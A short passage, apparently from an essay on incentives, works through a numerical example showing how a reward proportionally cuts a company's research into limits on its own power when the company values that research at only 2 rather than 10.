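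That example assumes that the company values both kinds of work equally, at 10. But a company has little reason to value research that might recommend limits on its own power. If it values that research at 2 and everything else stays the same, it does 1.0 units of the research without the reward and 0.5 units with it. The reward still reduces the research by half a unit, but that is now half of what the company was doing.
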